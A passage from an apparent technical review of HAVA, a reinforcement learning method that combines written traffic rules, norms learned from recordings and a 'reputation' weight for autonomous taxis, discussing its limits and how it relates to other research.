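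Varys and colleagues say that HAVA satisfies the first requirement fully, that the written rules satisfy the second and that the learned norms satisfy the third. The system as a whole therefore meets all three, but no single norm in it does. A taxi could cite the speed limit but couldn't explain why it braked gently, because that norm exists only as numbers in a neural network. A passenger also couldn't teach the taxi a new social norm just by stating it. She would need recordings and somebody to retrain the model.

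Varys and colleagues acknowledge that HAVA accepts any legal behaviour in the learned set, so if a few drivers in the recordings are aggressive but break no law, the agent may learn to drive like them. They suggest considering how often each behaviour occurs. This could help with rare bad habits but not with common ones.

### A reputation that nobody else knows

HAVA calls its weight "reputation", but its 31 references include none of the agent-society studies of reputation, such as the "finders keepers" simulations or the work of Conte and Paolucci. They cover shielding, Neufeld's work on norm-guided learning, machine ethics, inverse reinforcement learning and learning from human feedback, along with the traffic simulator and the learning algorithms, but not restraining bolts. HAVA is therefore best read as a reward-shaping method, like the penalties in the previous section.

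The two kinds of reputation also fail in different ways. HAVA calculates the weight from the agent's own choices, so lies and rumours can't distort it. Errors in the weight come from the rules and the trained model.

The weight also stays in use after training, because the trained policy takes it as an input. A taxi that has just committed a serious violation would then drive with its weight near 0, and during training, further violations at that weight reduced its reward only slightly. The junction experiment doesn't show whether this makes the taxi drive worse, because it reports results only for whole crossings.

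Later research addresses the related problem of learning which values a society puts first. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues want agents to adapt to users who rank values differently. HAVA's designer instead fixes the most important ranking in advance by deciding which norms to write down as rules.

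HAVA works only on agents whose training the designer controls, so it can't regulate other people's programs in an open marketplace, whatever the designer puts into the two sets.
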